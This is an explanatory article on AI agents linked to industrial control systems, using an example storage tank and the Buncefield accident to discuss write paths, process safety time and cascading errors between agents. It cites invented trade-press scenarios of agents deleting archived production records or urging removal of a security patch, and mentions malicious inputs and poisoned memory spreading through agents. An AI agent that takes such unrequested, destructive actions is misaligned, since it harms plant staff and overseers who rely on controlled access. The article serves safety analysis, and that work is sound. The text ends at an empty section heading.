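# AI agents connected to industrial control systems: how agent failures could reach physical processes, and how to contain and test for them

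## What does it mean to connect an AI agent to an industrial control system?

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, operator screens and networks that run a physical process, such as a refinery, a water works or a pipeline. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles data. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Connecting an agent to a control system can mean anything from giving it a spreadsheet of yesterday's readings to letting it reprogram the controllers, and the risk depends largely on which kind of access the plant allows.

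### One tank and its control loop

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, applies the correction to the process. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the loop repeats.

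An imaginary storage tank has a cross-section of 100 m², so each metre of depth holds 100 m³ of liquid. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves as customers draw it. A level sensor sends the depth to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors by running a fixed program many times a second. The PLC also stores a setpoint, the target level, which is normally 6 m. When the sensor reads 6.1 m, the program closes the inlet valve slightly, and when it reads 5.9 m, the program opens it slightly, both without human intervention.

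The operator follows all this through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software people use to monitor and control a process. The operator's screen shows the level, the valve position and the setpoint, and has a field for entering a new setpoint. If the level reaches 8 m, an alarm sounds, and the operator must find the cause and stop the inflow. If the level reaches 9 m, an automatic trip uses its own sensor, logic and valve to shut off the inflow and keep the tank from overflowing at 10 m. The trip is a small safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment used only to bring the process to a safe state, and it does not use the setpoint.

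Now suppose inflow exceeds outflow by 600 m³ an hour. Over an area of 100 m², the level rises 6 m an hour, or 1 m every ten minutes. Starting from the normal 6 m, the alarm sounds after 20 minutes and the trip acts after 30. Without either, the liquid overflows after 40 minutes.

These round numbers are realistic. On the night of 10 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling from a pipeline at 550 m³ an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). From about 3.00 am its level gauge showed an unchanging reading as filling continued, and the tank should have been full by 5.20 am. Much like the invented tank, it had a gauge for the staff and an independent high-level switch to shut off the flow. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major-hazard sites, records that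 the gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. Explosions and a large fire followed. No AI was involved, and equipment like this can also fail in a plant that uses an agent.

### The Purdue levels

A whole plant has many loops, plus the computers that supervise them and the offices that plan the work. Engineers usually map these with the Purdue model, which has levels running from the equipment that touches the process up to head office. Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s, according to *What is the Purdue Model*. The levels below follow Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

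| Level | Typical equipment | At the example tank |
|---|---|---|
| 5: enterprise network | Company-wide email, personnel and customer systems | Head office accounts |
| 4: business network | Office computers at the site | The planner's PC with the delivery schedule |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Site historian, engineering workstations | The stored level readings; the computer used to program the PLC |
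| 2: local supervision | Operator screens, alarm servers | The operator's screen and the 8 m alarm |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | The PLC that holds the level |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The level sensor and the inlet valve |

The two Level 3 machines that matter most for an agent are the historian and the engineering workstation. The historian is the database of process readings, so it holds most of the data an agent could use to learn about the tank. Engineers program the controllers from the engineering workstation, so anyone using it can change the rule that controls the valve.

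The border between IT and OT lies between Levels 4 and 3. Mathezer observes that devices at lower levels have more access to the critical process and fewer defences of their own, so they rely on the surrounding network for protection. NIST therefore recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels. Under such rules, the planner's PC at Level 4 cannot send anything directly to the operator's screen, the PLC or the valve.

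The level numbers in the table vary between sources. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, an industry body's summary of a related standard, puts PLCs at Level 2 and SCADA and historians at Level 3. Mathezer himself puts a historian at Level 2 if it serves a single process. Level 5 is a later addition. Nasby (2019), a workshop handout, notes that the true Purdue model stops at Level 4 because its designers did not anticipate applications hosted outside the company. The phrase "an agent at Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the source of the numbering is given.

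People also disagree about whether the scheme still fits. Its designers never intended it as a security model, and critics hold that cloud services and the demand for real-time plant data have broken the strict hierarchy. Mathezer answers that sorting equipment by function still helps people decide where to put defences, even where the layers no longer match how the equipment is connected. That seems right for the tank, whose sensor, PLC and valve are still at their original levels. It works less well for an agent, which might read from the historian at Level 3, run on a model in a distant data centre and send its result to a controller at Level 1.

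### How an agent differs from older automation

Plants have used automatic decisions for decades, so the word "AI" can obscure what is new. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, distinguishes several AI techniques. It classifies ladder logic, the notation in which engineers write many PLC programs, as a form of AI without machine learning.

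The tank's PLC runs a fixed program of this kind. An engineer can read it line by line and work out what the valve will do at any level. From the same starting state, the same readings always produce the same valve movement.

Engineers train a predictive model on data, perhaps two years of readings from the historian, to forecast the level an hour ahead or flag a valve that has begun to stick. Its inner workings may be opaque, and CISA warns that its accuracy can drift when the process no longer resembles the training data. But the form of its output is fixed in advance. A level forecast is always a number in metres, and it doesn't move any equipment by itself.

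Suppose the planner writes in the shift log, "Big customer drawing 300 m³ this afternoon, please don't let us run low." The PLC has no input for this sentence. The predictive model could forecast the level if somebody entered the 300 m³ in the right field. An agent built on a large language model, which is trained to process and produce ordinary language, can start from the sentence itself. It might look up the delivery time, query the historian for the present level, calculate that the withdrawal will lower the level by 3 m, and propose a setpoint of 7 m for the morning. No engineer wrote down that sequence of steps. On another run with the same log entry, the agent might propose 8 m, which would raise the tank to its alarm level, or it might ask the planner a question instead of proposing a setpoint.

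The variation is partly deliberate. CISA explains that engineers usually build randomness into how language models produce text, so the same input does not always give the same response. Reducing the randomness would narrow the range of responses, but the agent would still be less predictable than a PLC, because two planners can word the same request in ways that lead to different plans. One correct run of a fixed program is good evidence about the next run under the same conditions, but one correct run of an agent is weaker evidence because the agent may behave differently next time.

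CISA's definition of an agent is somewhat wider than this and includes systems that combine other kinds of machine learning, but the new questions come from agents built on language models. The agencies say that predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while language models work at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

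### Five grades of connection

The Purdue levels describe an agent's position poorly, so it is more useful to ask about its write path, which is any chain of software or people through which the agent's output can change what a controller does. No standard grades agents by write path. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by two employees of a firm that builds control systems, describes a progression from monitoring through recommendation to autonomous control. CISA distinguishes passive AI systems from active ones that directly influence control. The five grades used here make finer distinctions across the same range and add a case that both schemes omit.

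*Reading exported data.* The plant copies the tank's level readings to the business network every few minutes, and the agent there writes a weekly report on how often the inlet valve moves. If it misreads a column, the report is wrong but the tank is unaffected. The direction of the connection matters a great deal. CISA prefers that the OT side push data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to the OT network. An agent that logs in to the historian and queries it is also only reading, but it needs to be given access into the plant.

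*Advising an operator.* The agent shows its output to a person who can act on it at once. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of an agent that notices that machine failures track the number of cycles run, not elapsed time, and recommends changing the maintenance schedule to match. An operator then looks at the evidence and decides. At the tank, the agent might suggest lowering the setpoint to 5.5 m before a large delivery, and the operator chooses whether to enter the number. This is already a write path, with a human as one link. How much protection that link gives depends on what the operator can check. An operator who approves forty suggestions a shift is probably a weaker filter than one who compares each suggestion with the level on the screen, and CISA lists overreliance among the risks for this reason.

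*Changing setpoints.* The agent sends a setpoint of 7 m directly to the PLC. NIST describes nested loops, in which one loop supplies the setpoint for another, and plants have long used supervisory software to supply setpoints. The PLC still moves the valve by its own fixed program, so the agent doesn't have to respond many times a second. But the PLC will also follow a bad setpoint. NIST's examples of accidental threats include an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint. If the tank's PLC received 60 instead of 6, and had no limit on the values it accepts, it would hold the inlet valve open indefinitely, because the level can never reach 60 m. A smaller error can also cause problems. With a setpoint of 8.5 m, the tank would settle above its alarm level and below its trip level, so the alarm would stay on and could no longer alert the operator to a new problem.

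*Writing or changing control programs.* The agent uses the engineering workstation to change the rule itself. It could reverse the valve's direction, so that a high level opens the inlet, or change the conversion from sensor signal to metres, so that a tank at 8 m shows as 6 m on the screen. An operator can see a wrong setpoint, but the screen can look normal when the program is faulty. At this grade, the agent may draft code that an engineer reads, tries on a simulated tank and loads, or it may load the code itself. Krans and Idzikowski treat the second arrangement, with an agent updating control logic in real time, as a longer-term prospect, and they expect human oversight to persist in high-risk settings even then. Many controllers also have a physical key switch, which NIST says should stay in the "Run" position except during active programming.

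An agent can reach a control system without any formal link to it. Suppose the plant has approved no agent and its network diagram shows none, but an engineer installs one on a laptop to tidy up log files. The same laptop has a remote session open to the engineering workstation. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, a trade-press article in Manufacturing Business Technology, points out that an agent running in a user's session has whatever access the user has. The article gives two scenarios. In one, an agent speeds up a laptop by deleting large, apparently unused files, which turn out to be archived production records on a shared drive. In the other, an agent restores a technician's lost connection by recommending the removal of a security patch. Both scenarios are invented, and neither affects a physical process. But with the same kind of access at the tank, an agent on the engineer's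 laptop could in principle do anything the engineer can do from that laptop, including changing the setpoint or the PLC's program.

The same grade includes agents that never use a plant account but maintain an IT service the plant depends on. For example, an agent that maintains the company's login server might lock a group of accounts by mistake. If the operators' screens check passwords against that server, the PLC keeps holding the level at 6 m, but nobody can log in to see the level or change the setpoint. Mathezer advises plants to run a login directory for the control network that is completely independent of the business one. This would remove the dependency, but a plant must first know that the dependency exists.

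The five grades are not ranked by danger. A program change that two engineers have reviewed may be safer than an unreviewed setpoint, and the informal case can be as harmless as reading or as far-reaching as reprogramming, depending on whose laptop is involved. Krans and Idzikowski write that most industrial deployments are still in the monitoring phase, but that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without any clear framework from their employers. They give no figures for either group, and informal use is harder to count because these tools do not appear on a plant's list of approved agents.

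## Why is a wrong action in a plant different from one in an IT system?

Restoring overwritten data can undo an agent's mistake in an IT system, but in a plant the mistake may already have changed the physical process. If an agent overwrites the delivery schedule on the business network with a wrong version, an administrator can restore last night's schedule from a backup, losing perhaps a morning's work. If the agent sends the example tank a setpoint of 60 m instead of 6 m, an engineer can restore the setpoint just as easily, but by then the inlet valve has been open for a while and the tank holds too much liquid.

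### What a backup can restore

In the tank's standard fault, inflow exceeds outflow by 600 m³ an hour, or 10 m³ a minute. If the engineer corrects the setpoint after 15 minutes, the level has reached 7.5 m. The PLC closes the valve, customers draw the tank down to 6 m, and there is no damage. If the alarm and the trip both fail and the engineer corrects the setpoint after 45 minutes, 50 m³ has already overflowed. Restoring programs and numbers from a backup would not reverse the overflow.

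At Buncefield, petrol was spilling from the tank by 5.37 am, and over 250 m³ had escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6.01, according to the COMAH Competent Authority. The example tank would spill that much in 25 minutes. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire engulfed over 20 fuel tanks and lasted five days. Fuel and firefighting foam seeped into the chalk below the site, a source of drinking water. The contamination did not affect supplies, but five years later the regulators could not rule out long-term pollution.

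Errors in plants and IT systems differ only in degree. Some IT errors cannot be undone, such as leaking a customer file, and many plant errors are as reversible as the 15-minute one above. But a wrong setpoint can push the process past a physical limit without further action, while a wrong file on a server usually has no effect until somebody uses it.

### Why "switch it off" is not always safe

When a program malfunctions in an office, people can usually stop it and investigate afterwards. NIST lists rebooting as an acceptable response in IT but often not in OT, where plants may have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The tank keeps filling while people read logs, and the fault can get worse. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. If the surplus at the example tank rose from 600 to 900 m³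 an hour just as the alarm sounded, the tank would overflow in about 13 minutes instead of 20.

The outcome also depends on what people switch off. Disconnecting the agent leaves its last setpoint in the PLC, which keeps the valve open to raise the level to 60 m. Cutting power to the PLC sends the valve to whatever position its designers chose for a lost signal, which could be open or shut. Closing the inlet stops the level rising, but the liquid in the pipeline then has to go somewhere else, and if the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, the reactor will eventually run short.

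The control room at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button on its screen, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop two of the three incoming pipelines, they had to telephone another terminal, use a manual call point on a neighbouring site, or rely on the high-level switch that had already failed. When staff finally pressed the fire alarm, it started the firewater pump, and investigators think a spark from that pump probably ignited the vapour.

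Stopping a whole process unit carries more risk than closing one valve. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), in its *Safety Digest*, describes startups and shutdowns as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. Temperatures, pressures and levels reach values they rarely reach otherwise, and people carry out steps they seldom practise. The digest cites a finding by an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, that most process safety incidents happen during startup, though startup takes up only a small part of a plant's life. According to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*, the digest also reports that incidents are five times more likely during startup than during normal operation, and that a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil found that half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

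Those figures differ, since one source puts a majority in startups alone and the other puts half in a wider group, but both suggest that startup is riskier than steady running. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) supports this, finding that startup was by far the most common initiator among the transient operations it examined. It adds that hazard analysis often concentrates on steady running, although most of the trouble occurs at other times. The figures mix planned stops with forced ones, so they don't show how much risk one unnecessary shutdown adds. Still, every needless stop commits the plant to a restart, which is the riskier period. The tank's trip is a safer kind of stop because engineers worked out in advance what closing that one valve would do.

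### Why the controller may not catch the mistake

An office server typically checks who sent a request and whether that user may make it. NIST notes that many OT systems lack password protection and encryption. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) trace this to engineers having designed many SCADA networks for isolated sites. If the tank's PLC uses a protocol without these protections, it will act on a correctly formed command from any device that can reach it, whether the command comes from the operator's screen or an agent on somebody's laptop.

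Adding the missing checks later is hard. A controller may not have the memory or computing power for them, and NIST warns that a plant can lose the vendor's support by installing third-party software without approval. Both the vendor and the plant need to test an update thoroughly before anyone loads it. Chigullapally and colleagues point out that patching often means halting production, so plants delay patches or skip them.

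Office equipment typically lasts three to five years, while OT often lasts 10 to 15 and can exceed 20. A PLC installed in 2011, without language models in mind, could easily still be running the tank in 2026. The supplier of the agent's model might replace that model several times in one year. The plant therefore usually has to add protection around the controller, such as a firewall that inspects the content of each command.

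Control loops also have deadlines, so their designers need a maximum delay that the system will never exceed, not just a good average response time. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take longer, and running the model in a distant data centre adds a variable network delay. CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the system takes part in control.

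How much a delay matters depends on the process. At the tank, an answer that arrives 30 seconds late changes the level by 5 cm, which is trivial. Chigullapally and colleagues write that in some industrial applications a delay of milliseconds can undermine the system. Most of the timing problem disappears if the agent only changes setpoints and leaves the fast loop to the PLC.

### Process safety time

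Process safety time is the time between a control failure and the hazardous event it leads to, assuming no protective layer acts. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) takes its definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries.

For a tank with vertical sides, the time to overflow is the cross-section multiplied by the remaining height, divided by the surplus flow. Rising from the normal level of 6 m to overflow at 10 m takes 100 m² × 4 m ÷ 600 m³ an hour, or 40 minutes.

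| Minutes since the failure | Level | Event | Minutes left before overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 m | Inflow starts to exceed outflow | 40 |
| 20 | 8 m | Alarm sounds | 20 |
| 30 | 9 m | Automatic trip acts | 10 |
| 40 | 10 m | Tank overflows | 0 |

The term is used inconsistently. Akintoye and Harrow quote the standard but then measure the time from the alarm, dividing the gap between the alarm value and the hazardous value by the rate of change. For the tank, this gives 20 minutes instead of 40. The refinery trade magazine PTQ avoids the confusion in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) by naming the intervals separately. By its definitions, the tank has a process safety time of 40 minutes and a time to trip of 30, which leaves 10 minutes for the sensor, logic and valve to complete the trip.

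The starting point matters for an agent because a mistaken setpoint can shorten the time left before an overflow without causing any visible fault. Suppose the agent sets the level to 7.9 m. The alarm stays silent, the PLC holds the level steady, and the screen looks normal. If the standard fault then begins, the alarm sounds after one minute, the trip acts after 11 and the tank overflows after 21. The shorter definition, measured from the alarm, still gives the operator 20 minutes, but the full process safety time has fallen by almost half. With a setpoint of 8.5 m, the alarm would already be on when the fault began, the trip would act five minutes into the fault, and the tank would overflow at 15 minutes.

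The arithmetic is this simple only because the tank fills at a constant rate. Akintoye and Harrow studied a distillation column in a chemical plant, where pressure and temperature do not rise at a constant rate, so they checked their estimates by simulating each fault. In one simulation, they closed a refrigerant valve and timed how long a compressor's discharge took to heat from its alarm value of 80°C to its limit of 120°C.

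### How long an operator needs

In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive asks plants to set alarm levels so that operators have enough time to carry out a defined response before the condition escalates. Akintoye and Harrow divide that response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. At the tank, the operator hears the alarm, decides whether the reading is real, and then looks for the cause, which could be a stuck valve, an unexpected delivery or a setpoint of 60 m. The operator then corrects the setpoint or closes the inlet, and waits for the valve to move. If an agent is still writing setpoints, its next write may undo the correction.

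*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the Process Safety Leadership Group drew up for British sites after the Buncefield explosion, gives advice on these steps. Closing a remotely operated valve is quick, but some responses require a radio call to a colleague, who walks across the site and turns a valve by hand. The group tells assessors to consider the newest operator, and also experienced operators who have never seen the particular alarm, which may be most of them on a well-run site.

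Published allowances vary widely. In two of its worked examples, the group allows five minutes from the high-level alarm until the flow stops completely. In a third, a company uses ten minutes, based on timed emergency exercises at its own tanks. API 2350, an American standard for preventing tank overfills, has default times of 15 or 30 minutes depending on the tank's category, according to *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, a page by the sensor manufacturer APG. For an alarm that counts as a protective layer, EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, recommends a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes, according to Akintoye and Harrow. The table applies each allowance to the example tank, starting at the 8 m alarm and assuming that the trip has failed and the inflow continues until the allowance ends.

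| Response time | Source | State of the tank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Process Safety Leadership Group, two examples | 8.5 m |
| 10 minutes | Process Safety Leadership Group, timed exercises | 9 m, the trip level |
| 15 minutes | API 2350, as given by APG | 9.5 m |
| 20 minutes | EEMUA 191, lower figure | 10 m, starting to overflow |
| 30 minutes | EEMUA 191, upper figure; API 2350 | 100 m³ spilled |

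The shorter times apply to tanks where the operator knows the fault and has a set response to it, and for that kind of event the example tank is reasonably safe. An agent's error is likely to be unfamiliar, at least the first few times, so the longer allowances seem the better guide. Under those allowances, the operator has either just enough time or too little. Many processes leave far less time. In all three column faults that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the operator had well under 20 minutes, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as effective protective layers.

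All these allowances also assume that the operator notices the alarm. After lightning struck the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators failed for hours to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion, they faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood that an operator can't manage effectively.

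At Buncefield, by contrast, the staff had about two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far longer than any allowance in the table. But the supervisors relied on alarms, and the stuck level reading could not trigger one.

### People and ordinary automation fail too

Neither accident involved AI, which raises a serious objection. Plants already depend on tired people and faulty instruments, so an agent should be compared with them, and it might notice things they miss. At Buncefield, the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, and they worked 12-hour shifts that sometimes added up to 84 hours in seven days. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, an abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attributes a disproportionate share of process safety incidents to cases where the required action went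 wrong or came too late.

The evidence shows that operators are an unreliable last defence, but it is a poor measure of their overall reliability because investigators study the days when people failed. The Buncefield gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and supervisors or the maintenance contractor had repeatedly freed it, but such fixes don't lead to accident reports. Whether the accident is called "human error" also depends partly on how far back the analysis goes, since the investigators traced the operators' difficulties to management that had tolerated bad equipment and excessive hours.

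The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) holds that engineers can estimate human performance but not calculate it, and doubts that a designer could confidently assume an operator will fail on only one alarm in 100. Engineers still have methods for estimating operator performance, and they use the results in their designs. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* notes that the British edition of IEC 61511 allows an operator to form part of a safety instrumented system. An engineer who wanted to treat an agent the same way would probably have to start from the plant's own records, because there is so little experience with agents in this role.

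An agent might well have caught the stuck gauge at Buncefield, because the level in a tank receiving 550 m³ an hour should rise unless the same amount is leaving. But later versions of Buncefield's gauging software could raise an alarm on this mismatch using a fixed rule. An agent's distinctive advantage would have been connecting shift notes, call-outs and fault logs to warn that the gauge kept sticking, though this would have depended on records the staff often did not make.

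The evidence for predictive models is better. Chigullapally and colleagues describe one that learned from three years of sensor data on industrial presses and predicted failures up to a month ahead. Another model scored 98% and 99.98% on two standard datasets from rotating machinery. These results support the claim that AI can catch faults people miss, although a good score on recorded data doesn't show how many false alarms a model would raise in a working plant. Both models only need to read data and warn somebody, so a plant can get much of this benefit without letting an agent change a setpoint.

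### When an agent would lower the total risk

For an agent that writes setpoints, the comparison depends on how often it acts as well as how likely each action is to be wrong. The Process Safety Leadership Group estimates the frequency of dangerous human errors by multiplying how often people do a task by the chance of an error each time. In its example, a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01, or about 0.52 errors a year.

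If an agent takes over the task and does it every hour with an error probability of 0.001, each decision is one-tenth as likely to be wrong as the person's. But the agent makes 8,760 decisions a year, so it makes about 8.8 errors, roughly 17 times as many as the person did. To match the person's total, it would need an error rate of about one in 17,000.

An agent that makes fewer errors is not necessarily safer, because some errors are harder to recover from than others. Occasionally setting the level to 6.3 m instead of 6 m does no harm, but an agent that holds it at 8.5 m removes the operator's warning, even if it rarely does so. An agent reduces the total risk only if the accidents it prevents outweigh those it causes, its errors leave enough time for a person or another system to correct them, and the operators stay as capable as they were before. CISA warns that false alarms from AI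 can distract operators and that relying on AI can erode the skills they need when it fails, so even an agent that performs well could make operators worse at their jobs.

A plant would struggle to demonstrate such a low error rate. If the decisions were independent and conditions stayed the same, engineers would need about 50,000 consecutive decisions without a dangerous error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 17,000. At one decision an hour, that takes nearly six years. Few suppliers would leave the same model in place for that long, and a new version could behave so differently that the old record would be a weak guide. The plant would also be running steadily for most of those hours, so even a perfect record would contain little evidence about startups.

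## How does one agent's error spread to others?

An error rate such as one in 17,000 describes an agent working alone. Operators of a plant with several agents also have to consider what happens when one agent's wrong output becomes another's input. This can start a cascade, a chain in which each failure causes the next, so that the total harm exceeds that of the first fault. Suppose an agent misreads the volume on a delivery note and records the wrong figure in a report. The error goes no further if nobody uses the report. But if a forecasting agent reads the report, a scheduling agent reads the forecast and a third agent orders liquid to match the schedule, then the forecast, schedule and order are also wrong, even though those three agents worked correctly from what they received.

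### How official guidance defines the risk

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The security company Tenable (2025) summarises the entry as an error or false signal in one agent that spreads through linked agents and amplifies the damage. Fainstein quotes the formal definition in *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*. It lists four starting faults: a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), a malicious input, a corrupted tool and a poisoned memory. The definition also requires the fault to grow into system-wide harm, so an error that passes through three agents before a person catches it would not count.

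In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) classify cascades as a structural risk, meaning one that comes from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. The cascades they describe can make systems unavailable and leak data as well as produce wrong answers. The agencies wrote for IT environments and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most tasks that affect a physical process.

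Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the narrowest definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August. In what they call a cascading reliability failure, an agent makes an ordinary mistake and the next agent accepts it as valid input. They treat false consensus, in which several agents agree on the same wrong conclusion, as a separate failure, which is useful because agents can all be wrong without passing an error to one another.

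Reid and colleagues also interviewed marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. But separate agents could interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Reid and colleagues did not report on industrial plants, but a plant that buys three agents from three suppliers could end up with an unplanned multi-agent system in the same way.

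### How errors pass between agents

In the simplest case, an agent carries out another agent's request without checking it against what the person originally asked for. The planner wrote in the log that a big customer was drawing 300 m³ "this afternoon". Suppose one agent shortens this to "hold tank at 7 m for big customer", leaving out the time, and a second agent proposes a setpoint of 7 m with no end time. The next day, a third agent mistakes 7 m for the normal level and adds another metre for the next delivery, which would bring the tank to its 8 m alarm level.

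Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields. A form with a required end time would have stopped this request at the second agent, though it would not have caught a wrong number in the right field. Later agents can't be relied on to catch such errors either. In a study by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

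Agents can also pick up an error from shared memory or data without exchanging messages. Suppose an agent records the tank's cross-section as 120 m² instead of 100 m² in a file of plant facts. Every agent that reads the file will calculate that a 300 m³ delivery lowers the level by 2.5 m, when it actually lowers it by 3 m. If the agent that checks the calculations uses the same file, it will confirm the wrong answer.

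If each agent instead keeps its own copy of the facts, the copies can come to disagree. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three agents, each built on a different company's model, that controlled lights and switches in a home. The agents had no common record, so each kept its own, based on the messages it received. The agents changed their copies independently until the copies conflicted, and nothing in the system detected the conflict.

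In a feedback loop, two agents use each other's outputs as inputs. A forecasting agent at the tank might estimate tomorrow's demand partly from the planned inflow, because high inflow has usually meant high demand. If a scheduling agent then plans the inflow from that forecast, a forecast that is slightly too high raises the planned inflow, which raises the next forecast. Each agent's output appears to confirm the other's, although neither agent has any new information about customer demand.

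Retries can multiply even when no message is false. Suppose a reporting agent asks a data agent for a tank's levels, the data agent calls a query tool, and the tool queries the plant's historian, which is responding slowly. If both agents and the tool each try three times before giving up, one question can send 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries to the already slow database. If only the query tool may retry, the maximum is three.

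The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks to one another until the traffic strains the system. Under this strain, some agents fail partway and produce invented outputs, which other agents accept as true. The agencies give no figures for how often this happens.

Finally, copies of one model can make the same mistake. Suppose three agents check each proposed setpoint, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, one in 1,000 dangerous setpoints gets past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions and always miss the same setpoints, one in ten gets through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

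Using different models gives limited protection against shared errors. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of this agreement could be chance, but two models guessing among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Discussion between agents can make the problem worse, because developers train language models to be agreeable, and agents tend to move towards the majority's answer even when it is wrong.

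### Two small models of growth

A feedback loop multiplies an error by a factor g, called the gain, each time the error goes round. An initial error e becomes e × gⁿ after n rounds, so it grows if g is above 1 and fades if g is below 1.

The gain depends on how strongly each agent responds to the other. Suppose the tank's forecasting agent raises its forecast by 0.8 m³ for each extra cubic metre in the plan. The scheduling agent adds a safety margin, so it raises the plan by 1.5 m³ for each extra cubic metre in the forecast. The gain is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Without the margin, the gain falls to 0.8. The table shows what happens to a 2% forecast error.

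| Rounds | g = 1.2 | g = 0.8 | g = 0.8, with a new 2% error each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 12.4% | 0.2% | 9.1% |

With a daily demand of 300 m³, the error in the first case grows from 6 m³ to 37 m³ in ten rounds, enough to change the tank's level by 37 cm. The last column shows that an error can grow even when the gain is below 1. If the error comes from a faulty sensor that the forecasting agent reads in every round, it approaches 2% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10%, five times the sensor's own error.

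In the second model, a faulty message reaches k agents, and each accepts it with probability p. An agent that accepts it sends a faulty message to k more agents. Each faulty message therefore produces k × p new ones on average, and the error tends to spread if this number exceeds 1. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, the number is 1.2. If a check catches half of the faulty messages that agents would otherwise accept, p falls to 0.15 and the number falls to 0.6. An outbreak then averages 2.5 faulty messages, including the first.

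A result above 1 makes spread possible but not certain. At 1.2, there is a 24% chance that none of the first four agents accepts the error, and in a large network about 60% of outbreaks die out. If engineers plant one error in a test and it disappears, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will too. A result below 1 doesn't guarantee safety either. In a chain where each agent reports to one other, k is 1, so k × p can never exceed 1. But if each agent accepts an error with probability 0.9, the error still survives four handoffs 66% of the time, which is a serious problem if the last agent can change a setpoint.

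The network model assumes that an agent passes an error on only once. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the model by letting an agent keep an error it has accepted until the error is corrected, which happens with probability δ in each round. If every agent writes to k others, an error begins to grow when k × p exceeds δ. When δ is 1, agents always drop the error after one round, and the condition becomes the earlier rule that k × p must exceed 1.

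When Xie and colleagues fitted their model to experiments, δ was between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped an error once they had accepted it. The check that catches half of the errors lowers k × p from 1.2 to 0.6, which stops the spread if δ is 1 but only slows it if δ is 0.025. With δ that low, a plant would need a way to remove errors that agents have already accepted, as well as filter new ones.

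All these models treat p and g as constants, although agents may question a large error more readily than a small one. They also treat agents as independent, although copies of one model may all accept the same message. They leave out how errors change as agents reword them, and the physical limits on how large an error can grow, such as a pipeline's maximum flow. They don't specify how long a round lasts, so ten rounds could take a minute or a week. Xie and colleagues call their threshold a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk. The models are still useful for working out which change to a system would help most.

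### What experiments have measured

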